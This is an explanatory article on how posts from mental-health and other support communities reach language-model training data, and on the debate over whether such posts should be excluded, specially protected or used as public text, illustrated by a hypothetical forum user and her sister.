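# Memorization of personal disclosures from support communities in language models

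## How personal disclosures reach language models

A language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Most of this text comes from the open web, including support communities, which are forums, subreddits (topic boards on Reddit) and groups where people with a shared difficulty discuss it and help each other. Members write about their own and other people's illness, abuse, addiction and suicidal thoughts. A model trained on these posts can retain particular passages and later reproduce them or reveal what they contain, which researchers call memorization. People disagree about how often this happens, what would prevent it, and whether developers should use the posts at all.

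### What people tell a support community

Many members post under a pseudonym, which leads them to disclose more. Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024) review the research on why in *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*. A pseudonym spares people the embarrassment of raising a subject face to face, and they share more readily when they feel hard to identify. Sharing brings them sympathy, company and practical knowledge. In subreddits devoted to a single diagnosis, such as Cushing's syndrome, some members have learned of a medical problem earlier than they otherwise would have. Some people open a "throwaway" account for one confession and then abandon it, but even those posts can contain enough detail to identify the writer.

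People mostly include the details in such posts deliberately. Someone who asks whether a drug is safe while breastfeeding, for example, has to name the drug. Krsek and colleagues used software to flag personal disclosures in posts by 21 Reddit users, then asked the users about the results. Participants agreed with 58% of the flags but changed only 15% of the flagged passages, and they rated the passages they left unchanged as especially important to the meaning of their posts.

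In *Protecting Vulnerable Voices*, Jangra, De and colleagues sampled 3,264 posts and comments by highly active members of r/lgbt, which they class as a support community. The sample included what those members wrote in other subreddits. Of the 3,264, 1,183 (36%) contained personal details. Gender and sexuality came up most, as one would expect of that group, but the team also marked 288 passages about employment, 269 about family, 200 about mental health, 173 about location and 130 about medical matters. The sample kept only posts with words like "I" and "our", so 36% is too high for Reddit as a whole. Some details are revealed indirectly, as when a mention of uterine cancer reveals the writer's sex. Much of the information concerns people who never posted anything, such as one writer's father, who died of a heart attack when the writer was ten.

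Ruth, a hypothetical user, writes 40 posts over two years in a public postnatal depression forum. She uses a pseudonym and never gives her real name. She mentions her town in one post and her job as a dental nurse in another. In several, she mentions her sister's bipolar disorder because she is afraid that she has it too.

### The routes into training data

The widest route is the web crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the collection has over 300 billion pages, grows by three to five billion a month, and leaves out pages that require a login. The crawl therefore misses closed Facebook groups but can copy Ruth's forum. Her forum's administrators had a good reason to leave it open, since a new mother awake at four in the morning can find and read it without registering.

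Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by format and by topic. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the corpus, or more than 16 billion tokens, and personal blogs made up 22.9%. By topic, health accounted for 6.5% and social life, including family and relationships, for 4.8%. These figures don't show how much of the corpus comes from support communities, because no category isolates them. The forum share includes arguments under news articles, and health includes veterinary science.

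Developers then filter the crawl for quality, and the choice of filter greatly affects the share of text that comes from forums. One filter that Wettig and colleagues examined, trained to select text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, raised the share to 12.4%. Another, which rates educational value, cut it to 4.4%. Developers can therefore cause a nearly threefold difference in the forum share of training data without making any decision about forums.

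Archives of Reddit are a more direct route. Pushshift, a project that collected Reddit posts in bulk for researchers, supplied the Reddit portion of Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe the corpus in unusual detail in *Dolma*. They started from 378 million Reddit posts and comments written between December 2005 and March 2023. They dropped anything its author had deleted or a moderator had removed, anything labelled "over 18", and anything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits. They also dropped opening posts under 400 characters, comments under 500, and comments with fewer than three votes. In a support thread, the length rule removes a reply such as "so sorry, I've been there" but keeps the long first-person account that prompted it.

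Soldaini and colleagues also stored every post and comment as a separate document, because models did better on benchmarks that way than when threads were kept together. This separates a disclosure from the conversation around it. They searched for only three kinds of personal data: email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They removed any Reddit post that contained one of these, but a post like Ruth's, which gives a town, a job and a diagnosis, would have passed this filter.

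Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 13 million passages from Dolma for qualities of storytelling. Reddit text scored high on conflict and on events told from inside one person's point of view. They released the passages with the scores and warned that someone could use them to retrieve sensitive personal disclosures. Reddit posts also circulate in archives outside the site. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) used a Pushshift dump, held by the Internet Archive and running to December 2022, to stand in for text that models have probably seen. Deleting a post from Reddit today does not remove it from copies like that one.

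Platforms also sell access to posts. Reddit announced licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024, and it has sued companies that it accuses of taking posts without permission, including Anthropic, which failed to keep the case in federal court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Posts may also reach models indirectly. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026), Reddit alleges that the defendants took posts from Google's search results. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* describes the allegation that SerpApi scraped the posts to sell to Perplexity, an AI search company, as training material.

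Finally, researchers deliberately build datasets from advice and support forums because people there write at length about real problems. *MentSum* (2022) took 24,119 posts from 43 mental health subreddits, each with a summary by its author, to train programs to summarize such posts. Privacy research also uses such disclosures. To teach models to recognise sensitive text, *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) used posts from a mental health forum, nearly 100,000 posts from r/legaladvice and over 150,000 from five mental health subreddits.

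Forum text can also be used for continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on a large body of text from one field. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a Yiddish language model, was trained partly on text from two discussion forums. Its developers removed user handles, email addresses and phone numbers, then cut the text into segments and shuffled them so that nobody could follow one account through the data.

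### Two documented examples

The best-known dataset of this kind comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts whose authors had added a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summary. Paid labelers judged which of two summaries was better, and the models learned from those judgements. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard step in training chatbots.

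Stiennon and colleagues' filtered dataset held 123,169 Reddit posts. In its training portion, 63,324 posts, or 54%, came from r/relationships. Another 8,691 came from r/relationship_advice, 1,997 from r/legaladvice, 1,582 from r/offmychest, 838 from r/BreakUps and 283 from r/AskDocs, where people ask doctors medical questions. The researchers noted that about two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and said they worried that the models might not work as well on other subjects. They used rough automatic rules to remove posts on certain topics, such as suicide and graphic sex, but a post about a husband's affair or a sister's drinking could stay in.

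*Olmo 3* (2025) documents newer training data from the Allen Institute for AI, which led the work on Dolma. Web pages from 104 Common Crawl dumps, running to the end of 2024, supply 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the main phase of training. Reddit is no longer a separate source in that phase. For a shorter later phase, the team picked subreddits that it considered academically relevant and had an OpenAI model rewrite posts and replies as multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of that phase. Ruth's forum would not qualify. But the description of the web pages mentions no step that removes forums, so open ones presumably still arrive with the crawl. After removing duplicates, the team also repeated the web text that its classifier rated highest, up to seven times over.

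*Olmo 3* describes a filter for PDFs that tie medical, biographical, employment or similar information to a specific individual. The developers considered whether each type of document was meant for the public, so a research article could name its authors and their employers, but a bank statement should be removed. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs that remained after earlier steps. The steps listed for web pages deal with spam, adult content, length, repetition and language, but include no comparable check, so a forum post about someone's psychiatric treatment is not screened the way a scanned letter about it would be.

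Outsiders can know all this only because the developers published it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which compares disclosure across model releases, shows that this can change from one release to the next. Meta listed seven sources and their shares for the first Llama model, but for Llama 2 it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources. Soldaini and colleagues found that the makers of commercial models disclosed little or nothing. They designed Dolma to follow common practice as far as it was known, so it is a fair but indirect guide to the training data of closed models.

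### What a model can retain

Training on this text repeats one step trillions of times. The model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training therefore lowers the sum of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over all the tokens *xₜ* in the data. The model mostly lowers this sum by learning general patterns, such as grammar, or that "postnatal" often comes before "depression". General patterns help much less with predicting the name of Ruth's town, so to predict it well, the model has to store something specific to her posts.

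Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. An extraction attack tries to recover such text by querying the model, for example by entering the first line of a post and checking whether the model returns the true continuation. A failed attack does not show that the model has retained nothing. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri et al., 2023) points out that extraction captures only what known methods can reach, and a different prompt may recover more.

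Semantic leakage occurs when a model reveals a fact from its training text in different words. Suppose someone asks a model about a dental nurse in Ruth's town who had postnatal depression, and the answer reveals that her sister is bipolar. The answer can disclose the sister's diagnosis without repeating any of Ruth's phrases, so a search for copied text could miss it.

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The usual sign is that the model assigns the text a higher probability than would be expected if it had not been trained on it. The tester already has the text, so the test gives only a yes or no. That answer can help the person who posted the text. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, mention auditors who want to know whether a developer used somebody's data.

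In all of these cases the model may just be guessing well, but this is very unlikely for long exact passages. If a model had an even chance of getting each token right, it would produce a particular run of 50 tokens less than once in a quadrillion attempts. Stock phrases and famous quotations are more predictable than that, but an ordinary forum post is not. Facts are easier to guess. A model that never saw Ruth's posts might still name bipolar disorder, because it is a fairly common thing for a frightened new mother to mention about a sister. Membership inference has the same weakness, because any competent model will assign relatively high probability to a post full of ordinary sentences, even if it never saw the post in training.

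Hartmann and colleagues describe the test that distinguishes memorization from guessing. A researcher trains a second model on the same data without the record, then runs the same attack on both models. If the attack recovers the diagnosis of Ruth's sister from the first model but not the second, the first had memorized it. Few people can afford to train a large model twice to check one post. The researcher also has to decide what to remove. Ruth mentions her sister in several posts, and other members may have quoted her, so removing one post would leave the fact in the data, and the second model might well learn it anyway.

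### Contextual integrity

Some people object to the posts being used for training at all, whether or not a model later reproduces them. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that privacy research focuses too narrowly on memorization, criticizes the lack of consent to the use of "public" text for training AI. Johnson and colleagues took nearly the opposite view of Dolma, concluding that their study needed no ethics review because people whose text was in the dataset could not have expected privacy.

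The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to argue about the use of a post without first settling whether the post is public or private. She holds that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. If a patient tells her doctor how much she drinks, the doctor can normally tell a specialist who is treating her, but giving her employer the same information would violate her privacy. The theory describes any such flow with five parameters.

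| Parameter | Meaning | Ruth's post about her sister |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The person whom the information is about | The sister, and Ruth where she compares herself |
| Sender | Whoever passes the information on | Ruth |
| Recipient | Whoever receives it | Other members, and anyone else who opens the page |
| Information type | What sort of information it is | A psychiatric diagnosis |
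| Transmission principle | The condition under which it may be passed on | Unwritten; perhaps "so that we can help each other" |

Changing any of the five parameters creates a different information flow, which needs its own justification. The transmission principle is the hardest to pin down for a forum. In a clinic, law and professional codes set out what confidentiality requires. Members of an open forum mostly infer what it requires from how others behave, and Ruth's sister, whose diagnosis was shared, had no say in those norms.

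## Three views: leave the posts out, protect them specially, or use them as public text

A developer who finds Ruth's forum in a web crawl can delete it, use it under special conditions, or treat it like any other page. Each option has informed defenders, though few write about support communities in particular. Computer scientists who study privacy have made the fullest case for leaving such posts out. Some medical AI researchers and Europe's data protection authorities prefer to set conditions. The case for treating the posts like any other text draws on a policy brief about privacy law and on experiments with models that help people in distress.

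### Leave them out

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) start from how people keep secrets. Someone who hears about a friend's divorce remembers it and judges whom she can tell. By that standard, a model that preserves privacy reveals private information only in the right contexts and to the right people. Models in 2022 could not make that judgement, so a developer would have had to find the secrets in the training text beforehand and work out who was entitled to know each one. Brown and colleagues argue that developers can do neither reliably.

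Finding the secrets is hard because no clear boundary separates text that reveals a secret from text that doesn't. In their example, Alice messages Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later tells Charlie the news. If a developer deletes Alice's messages, Bob's question remains, and a reader could infer the divorce from it. Deleting the whole conversation still leaves Bob's message to Charlie. On Ruth's forum, any member could similarly expose what she disclosed by asking how long her sister has been on lithium or by mentioning Ruth's family in their own thread.

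Software can find a card number or a phone number by its format, and Brown and colleagues think it is useful for that. It does much worse when someone spells out an email address in words or writes "she" instead of a name. Removing duplicates doesn't help either when people discuss one secret in many different ways. For example, about 300 journalists wrote to each other for a year about the Panama Papers, a leak of documents on offshore companies, before they published anything. A model trained on their emails could have learned the subject of the investigation from many different messages, even with duplicates removed.

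This step of the argument is weaker now than when it was made. Brown and colleagues cited research on chatbots that responded to talk of a mental health crisis with "can you repeat that". A current model would easily connect Bob's question with a divorce, and a developer could use one to screen training text for such hints. But the model would still lack information that the text leaves out, such as whether Alice has since told everyone she knows. Brown and colleagues point out that human readers have the same problem.

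It is also hard to decide who may know a secret. Brown and colleagues reject the idea that a fact stops being private once a certain number of people know it. Their examples include a company credit card number, which more than a hundred employees may share while it stays secret from everyone else, and a support group forum, where someone might tell her closest secrets to a fairly broad audience. Ruth's posts could likewise have two thousand readers and still be meant only for people dealing with postnatal depression. But the company chooses who gets the card number, while anyone can open Ruth's forum, so only the members' shared understanding of what the posts are for could make them private.

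They think asking permission would not solve this, because people mostly cannot give informed consent. Even specialists only partly understand how much models retain and how well the defences work, so a member who clicks "agree" cannot know what she is agreeing to. The information also often concerns several people. Brown and colleagues found an email in which an employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, sent a colleague the social security number of the employee's wife. The wife had written nothing, so withholding her own messages would not have protected her. Ruth's sister is in the same position. Brown and colleagues conclude that consent would be meaningful only if everyone who shares a piece of information agreed to its release.

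Developers often say that they use only text that is already public. Brown and colleagues reply that text can be publicly accessible without being intended for the public. Hackers leak emails, harassers post a victim's address, and users misjudge their privacy settings. Even people who publish information deliberately do so for a particular purpose. One programmer put a name, address and phone number on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as contact information, and researchers later extracted those details from a language model. A model may also preserve the old version of a web page after its author edits or deletes it. Brown and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should train only on text explicitly intended for fully public use, both now and in the future. They would let a model learn from someone's private text as long as only that person uses the model.

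To apply this rule, somebody has to decide what each author intended. Brown and colleagues admit that separating out such text "remains challenging", and they offer no procedure. Ruth's forum illustrates the difficulty. Its administrators left it open so that strangers could read it, and Ruth wrote partly for women she would never meet. In that sense she intended her posts for the public. She probably did not intend them for a company building a chatbot, but neither did most people who wrote web pages before 2022, including people who wrote recipes and football reports.

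A developer could use the type of site to judge whether an author meant the public to read a text. Dropping forums, comment sections and personal blogs would leave more than two thirds of the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, and keeping the blogs would leave over nine tenths. Sorting by site would still miss a good deal. A woman who describes her brother's addiction in a published memoir plainly intends the public to read it, but the brother may never have agreed. If the author's intention is enough, Ruth's sister would lose her protection once Ruth wrote about her in a book. Requiring consent from everyone who shares a secret, as Brown and colleagues do for private messages, would mean also dropping much biography and journalism.

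The proposal is therefore hard to apply as a rule for the whole web. It is easier to defend for support communities alone, because it doesn't take a complete theory of public intention to doubt that posts on a postnatal depression forum were meant for the public.

Some campaigners would go further than Brown and colleagues. *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), from France's data protection authority, CNIL, summarises 62 responses to a consultation on AI training. Several respondents wanted a ban on scraping, the automated copying of web pages. One civil society group argued that developers cannot tell sensitive data from the other data they collect, and that regulators should not let them process personal data from the web on a large scale until they can.

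### Use them as public text

Stout (2026) argues in *LLMs Are Not Databases* that regulators misunderstand what a model contains. A database would hold a record for Ruth that someone could look up, whereas a model's parameters encode how likely each token is to follow others, and most of what the model produces is new text. Models do sometimes copy text word for word, but Stout puts this at roughly 1–4% of test passages in recent evaluations of leading models and says it occurs mostly in repeated or highly predictable text, such as software licences, email signatures and contact lines.

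The people most exposed are therefore those with a large online presence, such as academics, journalists and public figures. A detail that a private person mentioned once is unlikely to reappear unless other sites have copied it widely. Long personal narratives are also hard to reproduce exactly, because they could continue in many ways at each point. By this reasoning, Ruth's posts are among the safer texts in the crawl.

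Stout also warns against counting guesses as leaks. If a model states that John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago, it may have combined a common name, a common profession and a big city. Regulators who treated every such sentence as a disclosure would push developers to suppress useful abilities without protecting anyone's data. Stout says US privacy law mostly imposes liability for disclosing or misusing information about identifiable people. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers, clearinghouses and firms that work for them, so it would not normally apply to a developer who trained a general model on health posts from the web.

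The contrast with a database is sound, and it matters for anyone drafting rules about access or deletion. The rarity of copying is less reassuring. The tests that Stout cites mostly use ordinary text, and Stout acknowledges that researchers need other methods to find out whether a model will reveal sensitive personal information. A low rate can still affect many people. For the Reddit posts and comments that Soldaini and colleagues started from, 1% would be nearly four million. Nobody has measured how often models copy those posts, and the true rate could be far lower.

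Stout considers only what a finished model discloses and sets aside whether developers may train on personal data at all. Stout also writes that verbatim reproduction is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for privacy risk, and the brief's copying figures do not cover semantic leakage. The brief therefore supports the premise that models seldom repeat support posts, but the case for using those posts also requires the premise that training wrongs nobody unless the model discloses something, which Stout does not defend.

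Stout is director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a non-profit research centre in Oregon that applies economic analysis to regulation. According to InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups, ICLE does not disclose its donors, but tax filings show that it received $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021 and, in 2022, $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies. Readers can check the brief's technical claims against the research it cites. ICLE's funding matters more for the brief's judgement that strict rules would cost society more than they would save, because Stout does not estimate either amount.

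Another argument for using the posts is that they could help chatbots respond to people in distress. Suppose a new mother asks a chatbot whether picturing herself dropping her baby means she is dangerous. Clinical texts define intrusive thoughts, but forum members describe having them in the words a frightened person would use, and other members answer. A model trained on those exchanges may recognise what she means and reply without scaring her further. If so, leaving the posts out to protect Ruth would hurt people in the position she was in when she first found the forum.

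Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, collected more than 310,000 pairs of posts and replies from r/SuicideWatch, a subreddit for people thinking about suicide. They trained a small open model on 42,503 examples built from well-rated replies, then trained it on pairs of replies to prefer the one that members had voted higher. Paid participants scored replies from 1 to 5 for empathy and for safety, meaning the avoidance of harmful or judgemental suggestions. After the second round of training, the model's replies averaged 4.36 for empathy and 4.47 for safety, compared with 2.93 and 3.15 for the original Reddit replies.

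Those are large gains over what members wrote, but the r/SuicideWatch data may not have caused them. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that Kim and colleagues used without this training, scored 4.27 for empathy and 4.52 for safety. Support posts may still be useful, because GPT-5-nano may have learned from similar posts during its own training. A fairer test would train the same model with and without support posts and ask people to rate both. The raters were also not the people in crisis, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt better afterwards.

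Kim and colleagues justify their use of the posts partly by saying that they are publicly available, but they still treated them with some special care. They removed identifying information and did not share the raw data. They designed their model to help human volunteers write replies, and to run on a community's own computers so that members' disclosures need not go to an outside company.

### Protect them specially

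*Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) sets out the most complete conditions, for using recorded therapy sessions. Patients first give explicit consent on a form that limits the recordings to research, and an ethics committee approves the plan. Researchers then remove names, addresses and other identifying details. If the dataset is small or too uniform, they generate artificial sessions instead. They test the result by trying to identify the patients, including by using other public datasets. They train the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change it. They then attack the trained model to see whether it reveals whose data it learned from.

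The case for this effort is that both the harm and the benefit are serious. Mandal and colleagues warn that a leaked record could expose a patient to blackmail or discrimination at work. They also think that AI could help with a shortage of therapists that leaves many people undiagnosed, and that models trained on too little data will be biased. They acknowledge that a patient's story can identify her after her name is removed, that artificial sessions can reproduce real ones, and that differential privacy often makes language models worse. Combining safeguards gives a later one the chance to catch what an earlier one missed.

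The scheme is hard to apply to a forum, starting with consent. A clinic can give its patients a consent form, but nobody can give one to the owner of a throwaway account abandoned in 2014, let alone to the relatives mentioned in its only post. If developers skip consent, they are left with technical precautions that the people being protected do not know about.

European regulators have reached a similar position. Their main statement is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, on which the EU's national regulators sit. The board acknowledges that people often don't know their data is being scraped. According to *Caught in the web*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the draft effectively rules out consent as the legal basis for scraping and points developers to "legitimate interests", which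 requires them to weigh their reasons against people's rights. Brown and colleagues also think consent is unworkable, but they conclude that developers should not use the text.

*EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, by the law firm Reed Smith, lists measures that would help a developer pass the test, including filtering, replacing identifiers, publishing a list of scraped sites, letting people opt out, and taking steps against memorization. Under the draft guidelines, incidentally collecting sensitive data, such as health information, is not automatically unlawful if the developer has safeguards in place before, during and after training.

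When a crawler copies a postnatal depression forum, it is difficult to call the collection of health information incidental, because nearly every page contains some. CNIL requires developers who cannot filter out sensitive data to exclude types of site that by their nature contain it. According to *Development of an AI system*, a summary of the French guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells, CNIL also recommends that developers keep a default exclusion list and gives health forums as an example. CNIL permits scraping in general, but its advice, applied to Ruth's forum, is close to that of Brown and colleagues.

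The consultation responses suggest that this part of the advice is not very controversial. Most respondents who discussed default exclusions welcomed them and said they were feasible. Even some who thought CNIL was asking for too much included avoiding sites full of personal data in the shorter list of measures they considered sufficient. An exclusion list works best for a forum with its own website. Reddit hosts support communities alongside thousands of others, so a developer would have to exclude individual subreddits or lose the whole site.

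Those who would leave the posts out think that setting conditions on their use is inadequate. They argue that filters and private training protect particular pieces of text, while a secret can spread through what many people write. Mistakes are also hard to reverse. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and that nobody can yet easily make a model unlearn something. But it argues that the board's requirements do not always account for these limits. If Ruth opts out after training, the developer can drop her posts from the next dataset, but the existing model has already learned from them.

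Safeguards may also fail to reassure members. CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026) warns that people who feel watched may begin to censor themselves. A member who hears that AI companies copy the forum, but not about their filters, might stop posting. The forum would then lose her questions and her answers to others, even if no model ever revealed anything she wrote.

Others consider the same conditions excessive. Several respondents told CNIL that promptly deleting irrelevant personal data would be disproportionate given its volume, and that nobody can define what is irrelevant to a general-purpose model. CNIL replied that developers must at least set precise criteria for what they collect and delete what they do not need. Some respondents thought a few measures were enough, including removing duplicates, training models to refuse certain requests, and filtering their output.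 Stout's evidence supports a similar objection. If a model is unlikely to repeat something a private person posted once, differential privacy would make the model worse to prevent a rare harm.

### What the disagreement turns on

Researchers can investigate part of this dispute by measuring how often models reveal, in any wording, something that a person posted only once, which Stout's figures on copying don't show. They can also test whether cleaning and private training still protect Ruth's sister when several members have mentioned her, and how much worse a model responds to people in distress when its training data includes no support community posts. If models almost never revealed a detail from a single post, it would be hard to justify the expense of the full scheme that Mandal and colleagues propose. There would be little reason to accept even a small risk to the people who wrote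 the posts if leaving them out made no difference to help-seekers.

There are other disagreements that no experiment could settle. A model might learn from Ruth's posts but never be able to reveal anything about her or her sister. Stout judges privacy by disclosure, and by that standard the model would violate nobody's privacy. Brown and colleagues' position is less clear. The model would meet their definition of privacy-preserving, because it could not expose people's data outside the context they expected. But they also hold that training a public model on text never meant for such a wide audience violates the expectations under which people shared it. They mention Crisis Text Line, a helpline that shared data from people texting its counsellors so that a for-profit company could improve customer service software. They regard the sharing itself as a violation, whatever the software produced.

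It is also unclear whose wishes should count. Ruth might be pleased that her account of her worst year could help someone else, while her sister might be appalled. An opt-out helps people who know they are in the data, so it would be more useful to Ruth than to her sister. The forum's administrators could refuse on everyone's behalf without having to find the sister, but they would also overrule members who wanted their posts used.

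Finally, people differ over how certain a developer must be that a model won't reveal what people disclosed. Brown and colleagues want a guarantee, because a model that resists today's attacks may not resist better ones later. Stout argues from how often leaks occur, and the regulators weigh the risk against the developer's purpose. People who agree that a model has a one in a million chance of revealing the sister's diagnosis could still disagree about whether a developer may take that chance without asking her.

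## Does training on a support post break the terms on which it was shared?

Ruth posted under two sets of terms. Whoever runs her forum wrote the first, and she accepted it when she registered. The other members set the second by example, answering each other kindly, describing their own bad nights, and not asking who anyone was.

Reddit's written terms cover AI directly. *PETLP* (2025), which proposes a procedure for using social media data in AI research, quotes rules that forbid anyone to train a model on Reddit content without Reddit's permission. The rules don't require permission from the members who wrote the posts. A company that scraped r/depression to train a model would therefore break the terms, while a company that paid Reddit for the same posts would not, although both models could learn the same things about the same people.

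The unwritten terms are harder to determine, and contextual integrity is a method for examining them. What Ruth wrote about her sister's bipolar disorder can spread in at least four ways.

| Parameter | Another member replies | A search engine lists the thread | A researcher quotes the post | A model trained on the post answers a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Ruth and her sister | Ruth and her sister | Ruth and her sister, as examples of a group | Ruth and her sister, or nobody in particular |
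| Sender | The member | The search company | The researcher | The company that runs the model |
| Recipient | Ruth, other members, passing readers | Anyone whose search matches, including people who know Ruth | Readers of the journal | Anyone who asks, for any reason |
| Information type | The diagnosis, perhaps with the member's own story | A line or two and a link | A chosen passage with an interpretation | Anything from a general lesson to the diagnosis itself |
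| Transmission principle | "So that we can help each other" | Relevance to the search, for as long as the page exists | Research ethics, sometimes with consent | The company's terms of use |

A reply changes the sender and little else, because the member passes the information back to the same readers for the same reason.

A search result changes the sender and the transmission principle. Whether it changes the recipient is less clear. Anyone could already open the page, but a colleague of the sister who searches for bipolar disorder and the town's name would probably never have browsed a postnatal depression forum. Still, the link leads to the thread, where the colleague can see what Ruth was asking, and it stops working if Ruth deletes the post. New mothers also find the forum by searching, so its administrators have a reason to let search engines index it.

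Researchers quote Reddit users fairly often. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, cites a survey of 727 research reports, of which 28.5% quoted users directly and 2.5% tried to disguise the quotations. Lobban, Caton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health*, object that readers can find the author of a quotation by searching for it online, and that a researcher can use someone's words to support a view that person rejects. A quotation therefore changes the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle, and the researcher's interpretation may change the information too. But a research article has a named author, so Ruth could at least write to that person and complain.

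The model's answer can change all five parameters. The stranger might be a student writing an essay or an insurer assessing a claim. The information type is the hardest to specify, because the model might produce the sister's diagnosis, a phrase of Ruth's, or just a better-informed remark about how postnatal depression feels. In the last case, the answer isn't about Ruth, so it would be odd to say the stranger had learned anything about her.

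### When a changed flow is a violation

A changed parameter doesn't prove that anyone did wrong. Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu, two computer scientists, explain what else the theory requires in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025). They draw four tenets from Nissenbaum's work:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of information.
2. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the privacy norms of its social setting.
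3. A description of a flow must give all five parameters. If one is missing, the analysis is inconclusive.
4. When a new flow breaks a norm, the analyst must compare it with the old arrangement and judge whether it is ethically legitimate.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu then graded nine works that apply the theory to language models. Seven gave all five parameters, but only one satisfied the first tenet and none satisfied the second or the fourth. Several equated privacy with secrecy and counted how often a model output "sensitive" information. Others told an AI agent to share as little as possible, or checked whether a model followed a statute such as HIPAA.

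Ruth's forum illustrates the first of these mistakes. She wants other members to know about her sister's diagnosis so they can help her. A researcher who counted every mention of a diagnosis as a leak would call the whole forum a privacy failure. The same researcher would find no privacy failure in a model that never repeated any of the posts, even if the developer had copied them against the wishes of every member.

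An act can be legal and still violate a norm, so checking the law isn't enough either. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give the example of photographing a stranger on a train. They also reject opinion polls as a substitute for norms. American doctors must report certain diseases to the authorities, and patients may well dislike this, but Nissenbaum considers it appropriate because it serves public health.

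All nine works concern how a chatbot or agent handles information while someone is using it, so the criticism has to be extended to cover training data. If neither laws nor polls reveal the norms, people have to work them out by discussion. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest involving academics, government representatives and people from industry, but a support community's members and moderators would surely know more about its norms. Polls are still a useful starting point, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept, and some polling evidence exists.

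### What people expect when they post

The closest evidence is a British study, *Understanding Safety in Online Mental Health Forums*, in which Marshall, Caton and colleagues surveyed 504 users of three forums and interviewed 42. Of those surveyed, 59.3% agreed that they felt safe to say anything because no one knew who they were, and 13.7% disagreed. One of the forums lets anybody read it and has groups for maternal mental health and postpartum psychosis, so it closely resembles Ruth's.

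People interviewed by Marshall and colleagues said they opened up because others had done so first. One said of the other members that "they're almost trusting you as much as you're trusting them". Another liked being anonymous in case a colleague or relative was reading. Marshall and colleagues report no questions about AI, but their results suggest an unwritten understanding that members are candid with each other and that nobody connects what they write to their lives offline. A developer that trains on the posts might keep them separate from members' offline lives, but it takes no part in the mutual disclosure.

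Reagle, by contrast, interviewed 30 Reddit users who had deleted posts from advice subreddits and found that most weren't very worried that copies survived in archives and datasets, provided that nobody could easily link the copies to them. Their situation differs from Ruth's, because they had posted in places such as r/AmItheAsshole, where strangers judge who behaved badly in a quarrel. Only about 7% of the users Reagle contacted replied, and the interviews covered archives, not chatbots.

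Lobban and colleagues show that a lot depends on how someone asks. They wanted to study posts from seven British mental health forums and had to find out for each one whether they could.

- One forum let new users choose whether to share posts with researchers, and could use the forum either way. Those who agreed had written 53% of its posts.
- Where nobody had offered that choice, hosts emailed users and asked for permission. About 4.8% gave it.
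- On open forums, the team announced the study and offered to remove anyone's posts. Nobody asked for removal, and one user called the explanation reassuring.

These figures come from different forums, so they aren't directly comparable, but people probably don't differ as much as 4.8% and 100% would imply. Many who ignored the email may have left years before, and many who raised no objection may never have seen the announcement. A developer who takes silence as agreement could claim nearly everyone's support, while a campaigner who takes it as refusal could claim nearly everyone's opposition. The same ambiguity affects a figure in ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*, where Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, put the number of users protesting in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million. Lobban and colleagues were also asking for something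 milder than AI training, since they removed names and places, paraphrased all quotations and limited the data to one project.

The most careful experiment on AI concerns chatbot conversations. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody obtained their conversations. Seven details varied at random, including who received the data, why, and whether the user had been asked. Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, giving 9,000 judgements on each question.

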